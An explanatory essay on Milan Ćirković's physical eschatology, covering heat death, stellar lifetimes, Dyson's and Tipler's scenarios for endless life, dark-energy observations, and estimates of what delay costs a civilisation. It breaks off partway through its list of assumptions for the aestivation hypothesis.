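# Milan Ćirković on physical eschatology and the far future of intelligent life

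## Physical eschatology and Ćirković's 2003 guide to it

Physical eschatology is the branch of astrophysics that studies the future of stars, galaxies, the universe and life within it. Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astrophysicist and philosopher at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, has written on it since 1999. In 2003 the *American Journal of Physics* published his annotated guide to the field's literature, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. Much of his writing on the far future concerns what intelligent beings could do then. He later also worked with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

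"Eschatology" is a theological word for doctrines about death, judgment and the end of the world. The British astronomer Martin Rees brought it into astrophysics in 1969, in the title of a paper on how a universe that stopped expanding would collapse. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could last in a universe that expands forever. In 1986 Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, worked out the limits that cosmology sets on computation. In 1997 Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin published "A dying universe", a long review that follows stars, galaxies and black holes through about 10^100 years, and gave the field its present name, physical eschatology. In *Entropy and Eschatology* (2002), Ćirković lists these four studies as the landmarks.

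### Heat death in an accelerating universe

The field's oldest idea, heat death, dates from 1854, when the German physicist Hermann Helmholtz applied the second law of thermodynamics to the whole universe. Engines, living cells and computers run on differences in energy, such as between hot and cold. In a closed system these differences even out, and entropy, which measures this evening out, rises towards a maximum. Heat death is the state in which no usable energy differences remain, so nothing can do work or compute.

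The universe may never reach heat death. In *Entropy and Eschatology*, a comment on an article by G. Kutrovátz about heat death in ancient and modern thermodynamics, Ćirković complains that Kutrovátz left out gravity. The young universe resembled heat death in having almost the same temperature everywhere, but its evenly spread matter had very low gravitational entropy. The clumping of that matter into galaxies and stars raised the total entropy enormously and made everything since possible. Steven Frautschi showed in 1982 that in an expanding universe containing only matter, the maximum possible entropy grows faster than the actual entropy. Activity in such a universe dwindles, but it never reaches heat death in Helmholtz's sense.

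The cosmological constant changes this. It is the simplest form of dark energy, a constant energy of empty space that makes the universe's expansion accelerate. In 1998 two teams observing distant supernovae found that the expansion is accelerating, and dark energy now makes up about 70% of the universe's energy density. That share can only rise, because matter thins out as space expands while the energy density of empty space stays the same. An accelerating universe has an event horizon, a distance beyond which no signal can ever reach us, and the finite region inside it can hold only a finite amount of entropy. Ćirković therefore defines heat death in such a universe as maximum entropy within the event horizon, and he concedes to Kutrovátz that it is inescapable.

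The horizon also gives off extremely faint radiation, which keeps the universe from cooling below about 10^-30 K. This minimum temperature sets a minimum energy for erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At today's background temperature of 2.7 K, that is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. At the minimum temperature it is about 10^-53 joules, so the same amount of energy would allow some 10^30 times as many erasures.

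### What the Resource Letter contains

Resource Letters are a long-running series of bibliographies meant to introduce physicists and teachers to unfamiliar fields. Ćirković lists 202 entries, grades them as elementary, intermediate or advanced, and assesses many of them in a line or two, often bluntly. The entries begin with the Sun and Earth, move outward to the whole universe, then turn to intelligent life and philosophy.

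| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| History, philosophy of prediction, popular reviews, books, conferences | 58 |
| Earth, Sun and Solar System | 9 |
| Stars, galaxies and black holes | 22 |
| The universe as a whole | 54 |
| Intelligent life and information processing | 13 |
| Vacuum decay (a sudden, destructive change in the state of empty space) | 10 |
| Theology, philosophy and sociology | 11 |
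| The Doomsday Argument (a statistical case that humanity will end fairly soon) | 25 |

The counts show how little research existed. The Doomsday Argument, which Ćirković treats as a side issue, has more entries than stars, galaxies and black holes combined, and only two entries deal with the future of the larger groupings of galaxies. He notes that the subject had unusually many popular books for such a small research literature. The Letter ends with a page of quotations. The last, "What in the world is physical eschatology?", comes from an anonymous referee who rejected one of his manuscripts in 2001.

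Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a philosophical study of life's place in the cosmos, cited the Letter as the review paper on physical eschatology. In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019), Ćirković and Balbi still called the field "nascent", as Ćirković had in the Letter, and noted that nobody had yet applied massive numerical simulations to it.

### How long things last

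The first deadline is the end of star formation. Stars lock up gas in dead remnants faster than they return it, so the supply must run out. Ćirković's first paper in the field, "Future of Galaxies and the Fate of Intelligent Beings" (1999), estimated when, using simple models in which fresh gas falls into a galaxy from outside. Ćirković and Balbi came back to the problem with what they call a toy model. Dividing the gas in a galaxy's disk by the rate at which stars use it gives a crude time to exhaustion, and for most of a sample of 61 nearby spiral galaxies the answer is under 3 billion years. They then let the gas density Σ change as

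dΣ/dt = −(1 − r)S + I(t)

where S is the rate of star formation, r the fraction of gas that stars give back (about 0.42 today) and I(t) the inflow from outside. They also stopped star formation below a threshold density, as observations suggest. The refinements roughly cancel, and the median time barely moves. Feedback between stars and gas makes any exact date unreliable, but star formation looks like a short episode beside the 10^13 years for which the smallest stars can go on shining.

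Black holes last far longer. They lose mass through Hawking radiation, a faint glow that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. Ćirković puts the lifetime of a black hole of one solar mass at about 10^65 years and that of one of galactic mass at about 10^98. These figures are consistent with each other because lifetime grows as the cube of the mass, so a black hole of 10^11 solar masses should last 10^33 times as long as one of one solar mass. But the first figure is too low. Current calculations give about 10^67 years, which raises the second figure to about 10^100, though the difference doesn't affect anything else in the Letter.

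His statement that black holes far outlast every other known object is less certain. It holds if protons decay, because dead stars would then dissolve long before black holes disappeared. But experiments have found no proton decay so far, and without it a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a Sun-like star, might survive for up to 10^1100 years before slow fusion destroyed it.

A recent proposal would shorten that drastically. In *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production*, published in a journal in 2025, Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) argue that an object can evaporate without an event horizon. In their picture, curved spacetime pulls apart the pairs of particles that constantly appear and vanish in empty space, and some of these particles escape with energy taken from the star. The lifetime then depends mainly on density ρ, scaling as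 ρ^(-3/2). A neutron star would last about 10^68 years, and a white dwarf, which is some ten million times less dense, about 10^78. The calculation assumes an opaque star of uniform density and keeps only the first terms of a longer series. Radboud University's press announcement, *Universe decays faster than thought, but still takes a long time*, compared 10^78 years with 10^1100, but the larger estimate applies only if protons do not decay.

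Other physicists had criticized the method before the paper appeared. The trio had introduced the formula in an earlier letter, and Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, tested it on cases where the exact answer is known. For a purely magnetic field, the true rate of particle creation is zero, but the formula gives a negative number, which would make a probability exceed one. The trio replied that further terms in the series could correct such failures and that the formula applies only to stationary situations. Ferreiro and colleagues answered with a stationary case, a universe containing only a cosmological constant, for which the formula again gives a negative result.

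Two later papers reach the same conclusion in different ways. *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions* (2024) contains a fuller expression with a factor that vanishes for any static field, so a weak, static gravitational field creates no particles. *Space-time toy model for Hawking radiation* (2024) gives a neutron star as a counterexample, because the field around the star settles into its lowest energy state and stays there. The mathematical physicist John Baez disputed the 2025 publication in a blog post titled *Dead Stars Don't Radiate*.

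Maxim Chernodub's *Conformal anomaly and gravitational pair production* (2023) supports the trio by deriving their rate from a known quantum effect, the conformal anomaly. Ferreiro and colleagues object that this anomaly has the same value whether or not a star radiates, so it cannot show whether one does. The critics have the stronger case because they rely on exact results, while the trio rely on a truncated series. The figure of 10^78 years is best treated as a conjecture.

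### Is the future as good a subject as the past?

Besides listing readings in the Letter, Ćirković argues that theory gives no reason at the outset to prefer ordinary cosmology, which reconstructs the past, to physical eschatology. He reasons that the laws of nature, apart from minor exceptions in particle physics, do not distinguish past from future, and he calls the preference a human prejudice.

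This is correct as a point about equations. Someone who knew the complete present state of an isolated system could use the same laws to calculate its past or its future. But nobody knows the complete state of anything large, and the past has also left records. Light from the early universe is still arriving, and astronomers can check their reconstructions against it. In the 2002 comment, Ćirković admires an argument of this kind by the Roman poet Lucretius, who reasoned that the world must be fairly young because an eternal one would have left far more monuments and songs than anyone can find. No such argument works for the future, because it has left no records. Ćirković limits his claim to "the theoretical domain", where it holds, but this makes it quite modest, since the main reason for trusting cosmology about the past is that it can be checked against records.

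Several of the Letter's own entries make the position harder. One is the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that even a perfect calculator would need to know that its laws of physics were complete, which no observation can establish. Ćirković places this at the core of the assumptions his field has to make. Popper's point applies to the past as well, but cosmologists look back only about 10^10 years, while physical eschatologists look ahead 10^100. An effect too weak to notice over the shorter span can determine the outcome over the longer one. The dispute about dead stars is an example. If Falcke and colleagues are right, the Moon loses roughly one proton every 10^40 years. No instrument could detect that, yet the same process would bring the end of the white dwarfs forward from 10^1100 years to 10^78.

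Another entry records a remark from A. Lawrence's 1983 review of a popular book on the fate of the universe. Lawrence wrote that we can test a theory of a once-only future only by waiting, and that a test needs a scientist to understand the result, so the only possible scientific theory about the future of life is that it survives. The joke is fair to predictions of extinction but too hard on the rest of the field, because astronomers can test a theory of the Sun's future today by observing older stars of the same kind. They can't test theories of the universe's future this way, because they have no second universe to observe. The cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Michael Turner argued in 1999 that if dark energy exists, no set of observations can settle how the universe will end, and Ćirković and Balbi accept this as a fundamental limit. In the Letter, Ćirković had written that we "almost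 certainly" live in a universe that will expand forever. That may well be right, but it assumes that dark energy will keep behaving as it does now.

Ćirković expects forecasts for the Solar System to be the firmest in the field, since they reach the least far ahead and rest on a mature theory of stars, but even the Earth's fate was still unsettled when he wrote. Late in its life the Sun will pulsate and swell until its surface comes close to the Earth's present orbit. According to Ćirković, a change of 1% or less in the Sun's radius as it pulsates decides whether the Earth evaporates. The most recent study he lists, from 2001, concluded that the Earth probably will evaporate, but called the matter controversial.

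Life is the hardest case, and Ćirković's own writings on it are in tension. In the Letter, he concedes that discussions of life stand "on a different footing" from predictions about stars, because biology still has no agreed definition of life or deep, predictive theory of it. Dyson had argued that nobody can calculate the long-range future in detail without including what intelligent beings will do. Ćirković drew a stronger conclusion in the 2002 comment, that a universe containing intelligent life should be studied as an open system, even though the universe seems to be the perfect example of a closed system.

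The universe cannot be an open system in the ordinary sense, because an open system exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings and the universe has none. Living things also obey the same laws as everything else, which is why Ćirković can accept that heat death is inescapable however clever they are. The physicist's model is open, though, because it has to include agents' choices, which nobody can yet derive from physics. Read that way, the argument is sound, but it weakens his claim a year later that the past and the future are equally calculable in theory. They cannot be if a future containing intelligence differs essentially from a past without it, as he holds.

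By 2019 Ćirković was defending a different symmetry, arguing with Balbi that we understand the far future at least as poorly as the distant past. They list the deliberate actions of advanced civilisations among the things that could dominate the universe's future and make any forecast fail. They also point out that time erases the traces of the distant past, so science may never explain why Venus has no large moon.

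## Can intelligent life last forever? Dyson's and Tipler's scenarios tested

The physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler each worked out a detailed scheme for endless life. Dyson's requires a universe that expands and cools forever, while Tipler's requires one that collapses. From 2000 on, Ćirković tested hopes for endless life against the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, first with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, and then with Marina Radujkov of the Petnica Science Center in Serbia.

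### Dyson's scheme: slow down, then sleep

Dyson assumed in 1979 that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, so life could leave flesh behind and take a form suited to the cold. He then proposed a scaling rule. Copy a creature exactly, but run the copy and its surroundings at half the temperature, and the copy will have the same experiences at half the speed. The number of moments a creature experiences, which Dyson called subjective time u, therefore depends on its temperature T:

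u = f ∫ T dt

The constant f gives a human at 300 K about one moment per second. Each moment also produces a fixed amount of entropy Q, which measures the creature's complexity. For a human, who gives off about 200 watts, Q is about 10^23 bits. Shedding that entropy costs energy in proportion to T, so a colder creature thinks more slowly and also spends less on each thought. Its total energy use is

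E = kfQ ∫ T² dt

Suppose life lets its temperature fall with time as t^-p. Its total experience is then infinite if p is at most 1, and its total energy use is finite if p is above 1/2. Any p in that range allows endless experience with a finite store of energy.

This simple version fails because of waste heat. A thinking creature produces heat in proportion to QT², but a body containing N electrons can radiate at most an amount proportional to NT³. As T falls, the capacity to radiate falls faster than the heat production, and below about (Q/N) × 10^-12 K the creature overheats. With Dyson's figures of Q = 10^33 bits for present humanity and N = 10^42 electrons for the Earth's biosphere, the limit is 10^-21 K. More electrons would lower it, but the supply of matter is finite.

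Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, thinking for a fraction g of the time and sleeping for the rest while its radiators keep working. If g falls in proportion to life's temperature T, which falls as t^-p, experience grows as the integral of t^-2p and energy use as the integral of t^-3p. So p must now be above 1/3 to keep total energy use finite, and no more than 1/2 to keep experience unlimited. Dyson chose 3/8 and calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. It would wake less and less often but never stop waking. The surroundings must cool at least as fast as life does, which they would in a universe containing only matter, where the background radiation cools as t^-2/3.

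### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler's *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986) gives two conditions for a universe to process and store an infinite number of bits. Space must be closed, meaning finite and curved back on itself. Its history must also end in a single point, in the technical sense that every region can exchange signals with every other right up to the end, so there are no event horizons. Tipler called this ending the Omega Point.

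In Tipler's scenario, life gets its energy from the collapse of the universe. Tipler (2007) explains in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that the total energy of a closed universe is zero, because the negative energy of gravity balances the positive energy of matter and radiation. As the universe shrinks towards zero size, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, and the energy available to life can rise without limit. Life would tap this energy by making the contraction uneven. Radiation is hotter from the direction in which space shrinks faster, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Dyson had calculated that an evenly collapsing universe would give only finite experience for infinite energy.

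Life would also steer the collapse so that light could circle the universe first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times, which would keep all regions in contact. As the universe grew hotter, each computation would take less time than the one before, so infinitely many would fit into the finite time left, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

Tipler also argues that the laws of physics require this ending. Hawking calculated that a black hole destroys the information inside it if it evaporates completely. Quantum mechanics forbids such a loss, so Tipler concludes that the universe must recollapse before any black hole can evaporate completely. A collapse without event horizons is overwhelmingly improbable unless intelligent beings guide it, so they must survive. The argument fails if information escapes from evaporating black holes. Martin Rees told Tipler that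 he and many other physicists did not accept Hawking's proof, and Hawking gave up the claim in 2004.

George Ellis and David Coule raised a different objection in 1994. The amount of information a region can hold shrinks with its size, so a universe collapsing to a point should end up holding none. Tipler replied in *Genesis* that this form of the limit cannot apply to a whole universe without event horizons, because the limit would then violate the second law of thermodynamics well before the end. His reply removes a contradiction but does not show that a real collapse would lack horizons.

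Acceleration is a more direct threat, and Tipler concedes that if it continues forever his theory is false. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* (2001), he inferred that it must stop, because otherwise black holes would evaporate. By 2007 he had proposed a mechanism in which the excess of matter over antimatter sustains dark energy, so civilisations that converted all their matter into energy would cancel the acceleration. They would have to do this everywhere, including beyond our event horizon, so he predicts other civilisations, roughly one in each region the size of the visible universe. He has no observations of the mechanism or these civilisations, and infers that they exist because his theory needs them.

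Ćirković has a mixed view of Tipler. Tipler's 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality* identified the Omega Point with God and promised that the dead would be resurrected as computer simulations. In the Resource Letter, Ćirković grants that the religious terms are sometimes appropriate, but finds them "mostly just funny or absurd". Yet he calls the 1986 study "the basic paper" linking astrophysics, information theory and intelligent communities, and he defends Tipler against several critics. He describes Ellis's review in *Nature* as "sometimes unwarranted" and the philosopher Mary Midgley's critique as over-sceptical, and he complains that the philosopher Graham Oppy unfairly judged the whole field by Tipler's theory. Separating Tipler's physics from his theology is sensible, because what a universe would need to support infinite computation is a proper question for physics, whether or not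 our universe meets the conditions.

### The Final Anthropic Hypothesis

In 1986 John Barrow and Tipler proposed a Final Anthropic Principle, which states that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and that, once it has arisen, it will never die out. In *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, Ćirković and Bostrom (2000) drop the first claim, which suggests that the universe has a purpose, and keep the second as a conjecture that observations could refute. They call this conjecture the Final Anthropic Hypothesis.

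The conjecture can mean that at least one civilisation lasts forever (the individual reading) or that new civilisations keep appearing, even if each one eventually dies out (the collective reading). A single everlasting civilisation would satisfy both. Ćirković and Bostrom adopt the individual reading because they want to know whether humanity's descendants could survive indefinitely, in the sense of performing infinitely many computations.

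They conclude that a positive cosmological constant refutes the hypothesis within any single universe. The expansion becomes exponential, and distant galaxies pass beyond the event horizon, which is about 17 billion light years away by their formula for the current value of the Hubble constant. Each civilisation is left with only the stars, gas and black holes that gravity holds together in its neighbourhood, and these eventually run out of usable energy.

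This is enough to answer Tipler, whose scenario needs the universe to collapse, but not Dyson, who designed his scheme to run on a finite store of energy. Against Dyson, Ćirković and Bostrom needed a further argument, about temperature. They cite his 1979 paper among those that found the prospects for life bleak in any open universe, though Dyson had concluded the opposite.

### The temperature floor

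Ćirković supplied it a year later. Ćirković and Radujkov (2001), in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, use Gary Gibbons and Hawking's formula for the temperature of the event horizon's radiation:

T = (ħc/k) √(Λ/12π²) ≈ 3.3 × 10^-30 h K

Here Λ is the cosmological constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c is the speed of light and h is the Hubble constant in units of 100 km/s/Mpc. With h at about 0.7, the minimum temperature is 2.3 × 10^-30 K. A civilisation could get colder than this only by running refrigerators, which would use more energy than the lower temperature saved.

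Dyson's own formulas then show why his scheme fails. Each moment of thought uses about kQT of energy, and T can no longer fall towards zero, so the total energy E must be at least kQu times the minimum temperature. Infinite experience therefore needs infinite energy. Hibernation spreads the moments out but doesn't lower the minimum energy each one needs.

The finite total is still enormous. Ćirković and Radujkov calculate that converting one solar mass entirely into energy would provide enough to process 7 × 10^69 bits at today's background temperature, or about 10^100 bits at the floor temperature. If a second of human experience takes 10^23 bits, as Dyson estimated, the larger figure amounts to about 10^77 seconds of experience.

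Ćirković and Radujkov also estimate when the universe will reach its temperature floor. If the background radiation were the only source of heat and cooled exponentially at the present expansion rate, it would take about 1,140 billion years, assuming h = 0.6. The expansion rate will settle about 16% below today's, which lengthens the wait, but the measured h is closer to 0.7, which shortens it. Correcting for both gives about 1,160 billion years. They point out that evaporating black holes, and decaying protons if protons decay, would keep the universe warmer for far longer. This delay doesn't save Dyson's scenario, because the universe would still eventually reach the floor.

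### Escape to other universes

If life cannot last in this universe, it might move to another. Ćirković and Bostrom take this possibility from Andrei Linde's theory of chaotic inflation, in which new universes keep forming within a larger multiverse. Travellers might reach them through wormholes, hypothetical tunnels through spacetime. Linde had suggested in 1988 that civilisations could survive by moving.

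Ćirković and Bostrom add that intelligent life must evolve and develop the means of travel before the universe's expansion becomes exponential. This deadline is too strict, because local stars will shine for trillions of years after that point, and a civilisation could use that time to build its wormhole. Taken literally, the deadline would also mean that humanity is already too late, since by their own calculation exponential expansion began 2 to 4 billion years ago.

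A more serious objection comes from the physicist Paul Davies, who asked in 1978 why communities of unlimited age do not already inhabit the universe if it is infinitely old. Ćirković and Bostrom apply the question to the multiverse. If civilisations can move between universes, one from a much older universe should have arrived here by now. The simplest explanation for their absence is that such travel is impossible, but then the Final Anthropic Hypothesis is false. Ćirković and Bostrom accept that the puzzle makes the hypothesis less likely.

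Their reply is that new universes may form faster than anyone can colonise them. They write this as

dN_C/dt < dN_D/dt

where N_C is the number of universes a civilisation has colonised and N_D is the number that exist. If the inequality holds, they say, the colonised fraction will tend to be negligible, so it is no surprise that nobody has come. They describe the inequality as an upper bound on the rate at which universes form, but it is a lower bound.

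It is also too weak, because a civilisation that colonised nine universes for every ten that formed would satisfy it and still end up occupying 90% of them. The reply works only if the colonised share shrinks towards zero. Even then it covers one civilisation at a time, and a growing multiverse would presumably produce many. Travel between universes may not be possible anyway. Ćirković's Letter lists a 2000 study by Jaume Garriga and colleagues, who found formidable obstacles to sending even information from one inflating region to another.

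### Krauss and Starkman against Dyson

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), argue that life cannot last forever in any expanding universe, with or without a cosmological constant. They begin with energy. A civilisation would have to rely on gravity to gather matter from ever greater distances, and in most universes expansion eventually overcomes the gravitational pull of any object. The exception is a flat universe dominated by matter, where ever larger structures can keep forming. But these structures eventually collapse into black holes, along with anyone living in them. Even a black hole could collect only a finite amount of radiation.

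Dyson could accept all of that, since he needs only finite energy. Krauss and Starkman therefore also argue against hibernation. Sleepers need an alarm clock, which uses energy. Any clock built from a finite number of particles will eventually break, and if it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will wake up to repair it.

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system has a lowest energy state, with a gap between it and the states above. Each computation that gives off heat leaves the system in a lower state, so infinitely many such computations would need infinitely many states, which a finite system does not have. Computers can in principle avoid giving off heat by never erasing anything. But a civilisation with finite memory could then only reshuffle the same data, and Krauss and Starkman do not count that as life. This also supports Ćirković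 and Radujkov's earlier decision to set aside computation without heat loss.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson answered that both sides could be right. He conceded that life cannot last forever if it is digital, storing information in separate states with fixed energy gaps. Analog life stores information in quantities that vary continuously. His example is the living cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, whose dust grains communicate by electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools it expands, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so there is no fixed gap at which thinking must stop.

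But the cloud must keep cooling and expanding forever. In a universe with a cosmological constant, it cannot cool below a minimum temperature or usefully grow larger than the event horizon. Dyson's answer therefore applies only to universes without a cosmological constant.

### Will dark energy stay constant?

The temperature-floor argument against Dyson's scheme depends on dark energy being exactly constant. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and a cosmological constant has w = −1. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, show that if w has any fixed value above −1, the horizon's temperature eventually falls as 1/t. Dyson's creatures need not cool faster than t^-1/2, so their surroundings stay colder than they are and his scheme works again. If w changes, the result depends on how it changes.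 In one common family of models, a slowly changing field φ with energy proportional to φ^n drives the acceleration, and Freese and Kinney find that Dyson's scheme then works only if n is below −2.

They also answer the argument about a lowest energy state, arguing that a growing horizon keeps making new, lower states available, though they call this reasoning speculative. They do not answer the problem of failing alarm clocks. They accept that acceleration limits the material available for memory, so although life could go on forever, no individual could.

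This weakens Ćirković and Bostrom's claim that observation has refuted the hypothesis within a single universe, since no measurement can establish that w is exactly −1. We can conclude only that if dark energy is a true cosmological constant, nobody in this universe can think forever.

Recent observations make the condition less secure. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025 its team combined its second data release with measurements of supernovae and the cosmic background radiation. Changing dark energy fitted the combined data better than constant dark energy did, by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on the supernova catalogue, which is below the five that physicists usually require.

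Other analyses of the same release disagree about how strong the evidence for changing dark energy is. Li and Wang (2025), in *Reconstructing dark energy with model independent methods after DESI DR2 BAO*, find departures from a cosmological constant reaching at least 2.13 standard deviations. Zhang, Xu and Sang (2025), in *Reconstruction of dark energy using DESI DR2*, find an expansion history consistent with a constant at two standard deviations, although their average value of w rose through −1 about 5 billion years ago. *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) objects that the signal comes from combining datasets, and that each should be analysed separately. It goes further than DESI by questioning the acceleration itself, and favours a future dominated by matter. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calls the mismatch with a constant "mild" and works out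 how errors in supernova distances could bias the result.

Even a confirmed change would not reveal the far future. Cosmologists often fit the data with w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. DESI's fits favour a negative w_a, which would make w grow without limit as the universe expands. The formula is a convenient summary of the past and was never meant for such times. The outcomes for Dyson and Tipler differ greatly depending on what dark energy does next:

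| Future of dark energy | Dyson's scheme | Tipler's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Stays exactly constant | Fails at the temperature floor | Fails, with no collapse |
| Thins out, with w fixed above −1 | Escapes the floor | Fails, with no collapse |
| Grows denser forever, with w fixed below −1 | Fails, as the expansion tears everything apart | Fails for the same reason |
| Gives way to attraction | Fails, as time runs out and the universe heats up | Gets its collapse |

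In 2025, Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model of the last kind to the new data. In their model, dark energy combines a very light field with a negative cosmological constant. As the field's energy fades, the negative constant comes to dominate and pulls the universe back together. Their best fit gives the universe a total lifetime of about 33 billion years, of which roughly 20 billion remain.

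Even if the universe collapses, Tipler's scenario also requires that it have no event horizons. Tipler, Graber and colleagues showed in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* (2000) that a field of the right kind could produce such an ending, but nothing in the DESI data points to one. Space must also be closed. Measurements show that space is so close to flat that, if it is closed, it is far larger than the region light could cross in 20 billion years. No single civilisation could spread far enough in that time to steer the collapse.

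## Expand now or wait? Two estimates of what time costs a civilisation

If dark energy stays constant, a civilisation can process only a finite amount of information, so it matters when it collects and uses its energy. Ćirković has estimated the effect of timing twice, and the results seem to conflict. In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), which he expanded in 2004 as *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he calculated that an enormous number of lives would be lost for every century of delay in colonising space. In a later paper with Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, he argued that a civilisation could gain far more by lying dormant until the universe is colder.

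### Counting observer-moments

The first argument measures a civilisation's success in observer-moments, short stretches of one observer's experience. Ćirković took the unit from Bostrom, who had introduced it for probability puzzles such as the Doomsday Argument. Counting people would be unfair, because an immortal would count no more than someone who died young. Ćirković writes the total as

Θ = ∫ N(t)⟨σ(t)⟩ dt

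where N(t) is the number of observers alive at time t, ⟨σ(t)⟩ is the average rate at which each of them has observer-moments, and the integral runs over the civilisation's whole lifetime. Cosmology limits that lifetime. It cannot begin before stars have made the heavy elements that life needs, and it cannot outlast the universe. Cosmology also limits N, because observers need energy, and the way matter clumps together determines how much energy a civilisation can reach.

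Ćirković then conjectures that an intelligent community tends to maximise Θ, other things being equal. He tells a story to show why such a community would care about cosmology. Astronomers in another universe believe that it contains only matter and will expand forever without accelerating. Their version of Dyson shows that life can continue indefinitely, so Θ has no upper limit and nobody is in a hurry. People devote themselves to art and personal development instead of colonising space. Then two surveys of distant objects reveal a cosmological constant. The universe therefore has an event horizon and a minimum temperature, so Θ is finite and people can no longer live at leisure. Ćirković thought that humanity was living through a milder version of this discovery.

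In the story, a community that maximises Θ loses nothing by waiting if the total is infinite, because an infinite total is still infinite after any finite delay. If the total is finite, every delay reduces it. How much anyone should hurry depends on what share of the total a delay removes, and the story gives no figure for that.

### The price of a century

Ćirković's calculation covers the Local Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, which holds about 10^15 solar masses of ordinary matter. He assumes that humanity will eventually use all of it, that nobody else will get there first, and that colonisation will unfold in the same way whenever it starts. A delay then wastes the energy that the stars radiate into space in the meantime.

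Ćirković sets the supercluster's brightness at 10^12 Suns, which is probably a few times too low. In a century, that many Suns give off 1.2 × 10^48 joules, enough energy to erase about 5 × 10^70 bits at today's background temperature of 2.73 K. He assumes that a civilisation could use 10% of that energy. He divides the resulting number of bits by 10^23, Dyson's figure for a human being, and gets 5 × 10^46 human lifetimes lost per century of delay.

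The division is wrong because Dyson's 10^23 bits covers only one moment, lasting about a second. Dividing by it gives a number of moments, and a life of 80 years contains about 2.5 × 10^9 of them, so the loss is closer to 2 × 10^37 lifetimes per century. Ćirković treats the 10^23 bits as a measure of a whole person's complexity, perhaps the length of the shortest program that would describe one. Dyson's figure does not measure that, and if it did, the division would give the number of people a civilisation could describe rather than the number of lives they could live. The figure of 5 × 10^46 is correct as a count of observer-moments, the unit Ćirković's own theory requires.

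The correction matters when comparing the figure with other estimates. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, quoted it as 10^46 lives beside his own estimate of 10^38, which is only about five times the corrected number. The agreement is partly luck. Ćirković assumed that computing takes much less energy but that each mind needs much more computing, and the two differences nearly cancel. Bostrom also objected that a lower bound should not assume that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy. Doing so would take extreme engineering, since a shell giving off the Sun's entire output at 3 K, barely above the background temperature, would need a radius of about half a light-year.

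The case for urgency doesn't depend on the error, because 2 × 10^37 is still far more than the 10^11 or so people who have ever lived. But a huge number of lives can be a tiny share of the possible future. The supercluster's ordinary matter has a rest energy of about 1.8 × 10^62 joules, and a century of starlight is about seven parts in 10^15 of that. For a civilisation that could get energy only from nuclear fusion, the share would be about one part in a trillion. Ćirković concludes that too much caution about colonising space may deprive humanity of "a substantial fraction" of its possible observer-moments, and may already have done so. His calculation doesn't support this without a further premise, such as that delay makes extinction more likely, which he also suggests.

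A civilisation that delays loses more to the expansion of the universe than it loses in starlight. Travelling at nearly the speed of light, it could still reach almost any galaxy inside the event horizon, but the amount of matter within reach shrinks by roughly two parts in 10^8 per century. Ćirković left this out because he took superclusters to be the largest structures that gravity would hold together. His later paper with Sandberg and Armstrong cites simulations in which the Milky Way and its close neighbours separate from the rest of the supercluster and are completely isolated within about 100 billion years. A civilisation that wants to use the whole supercluster as one system therefore has a limited, though very long, time to do so.

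The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Ćirković calls it "highly uncertain" and defends it as a working hypothesis, mainly on the grounds that maximising observer-moments is a precondition for maximising anything else a civilisation might want. That claim is too strong, since a civilisation that valued great art, or a small number of very good lives, would need some observer-moments but not as many as possible. Θ also gives a moment of agony the same weight as a moment of joy, so a civilisation that cared about welfare might well prefer a smaller total. Humanity, the only intelligent community we know of, is not obviously maximising Θ either, since Ćirković himself is almost certain that its exponential population growth will stop. He allows that maximising Θ may be only one goal among several. That makes the conjecture easier to believe, but we can no longer infer from it how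 much else a civilisation would give up for more observer-moments.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume only that more resources help with nearly all goals, and that the amount of information a civilisation can process is a good measure of what its resources can achieve. This premise is weaker and easier to accept because it doesn't specify what the civilisation is computing.

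In 2002 Ćirković had assumed that a civilisation would compute at today's background temperature. If it instead stored its energy until the universe neared the temperature floor, each joule would power about 10^30 times as much computation. The mass of the Earth, converted into energy, would then power about a hundred times as much computation as the observable universe could today. Even computers designed to avoid erasure would benefit, because correcting errors still requires some erasure.

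Sandberg and colleagues use this to answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations in such an old universe. Perhaps the aliens expanded long ago and are now aestivating, which means sleeping through a season that is too warm. The hypothesis has six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space and control what is there.
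3. They have solved their coordination problems, so no faction starts spending early.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
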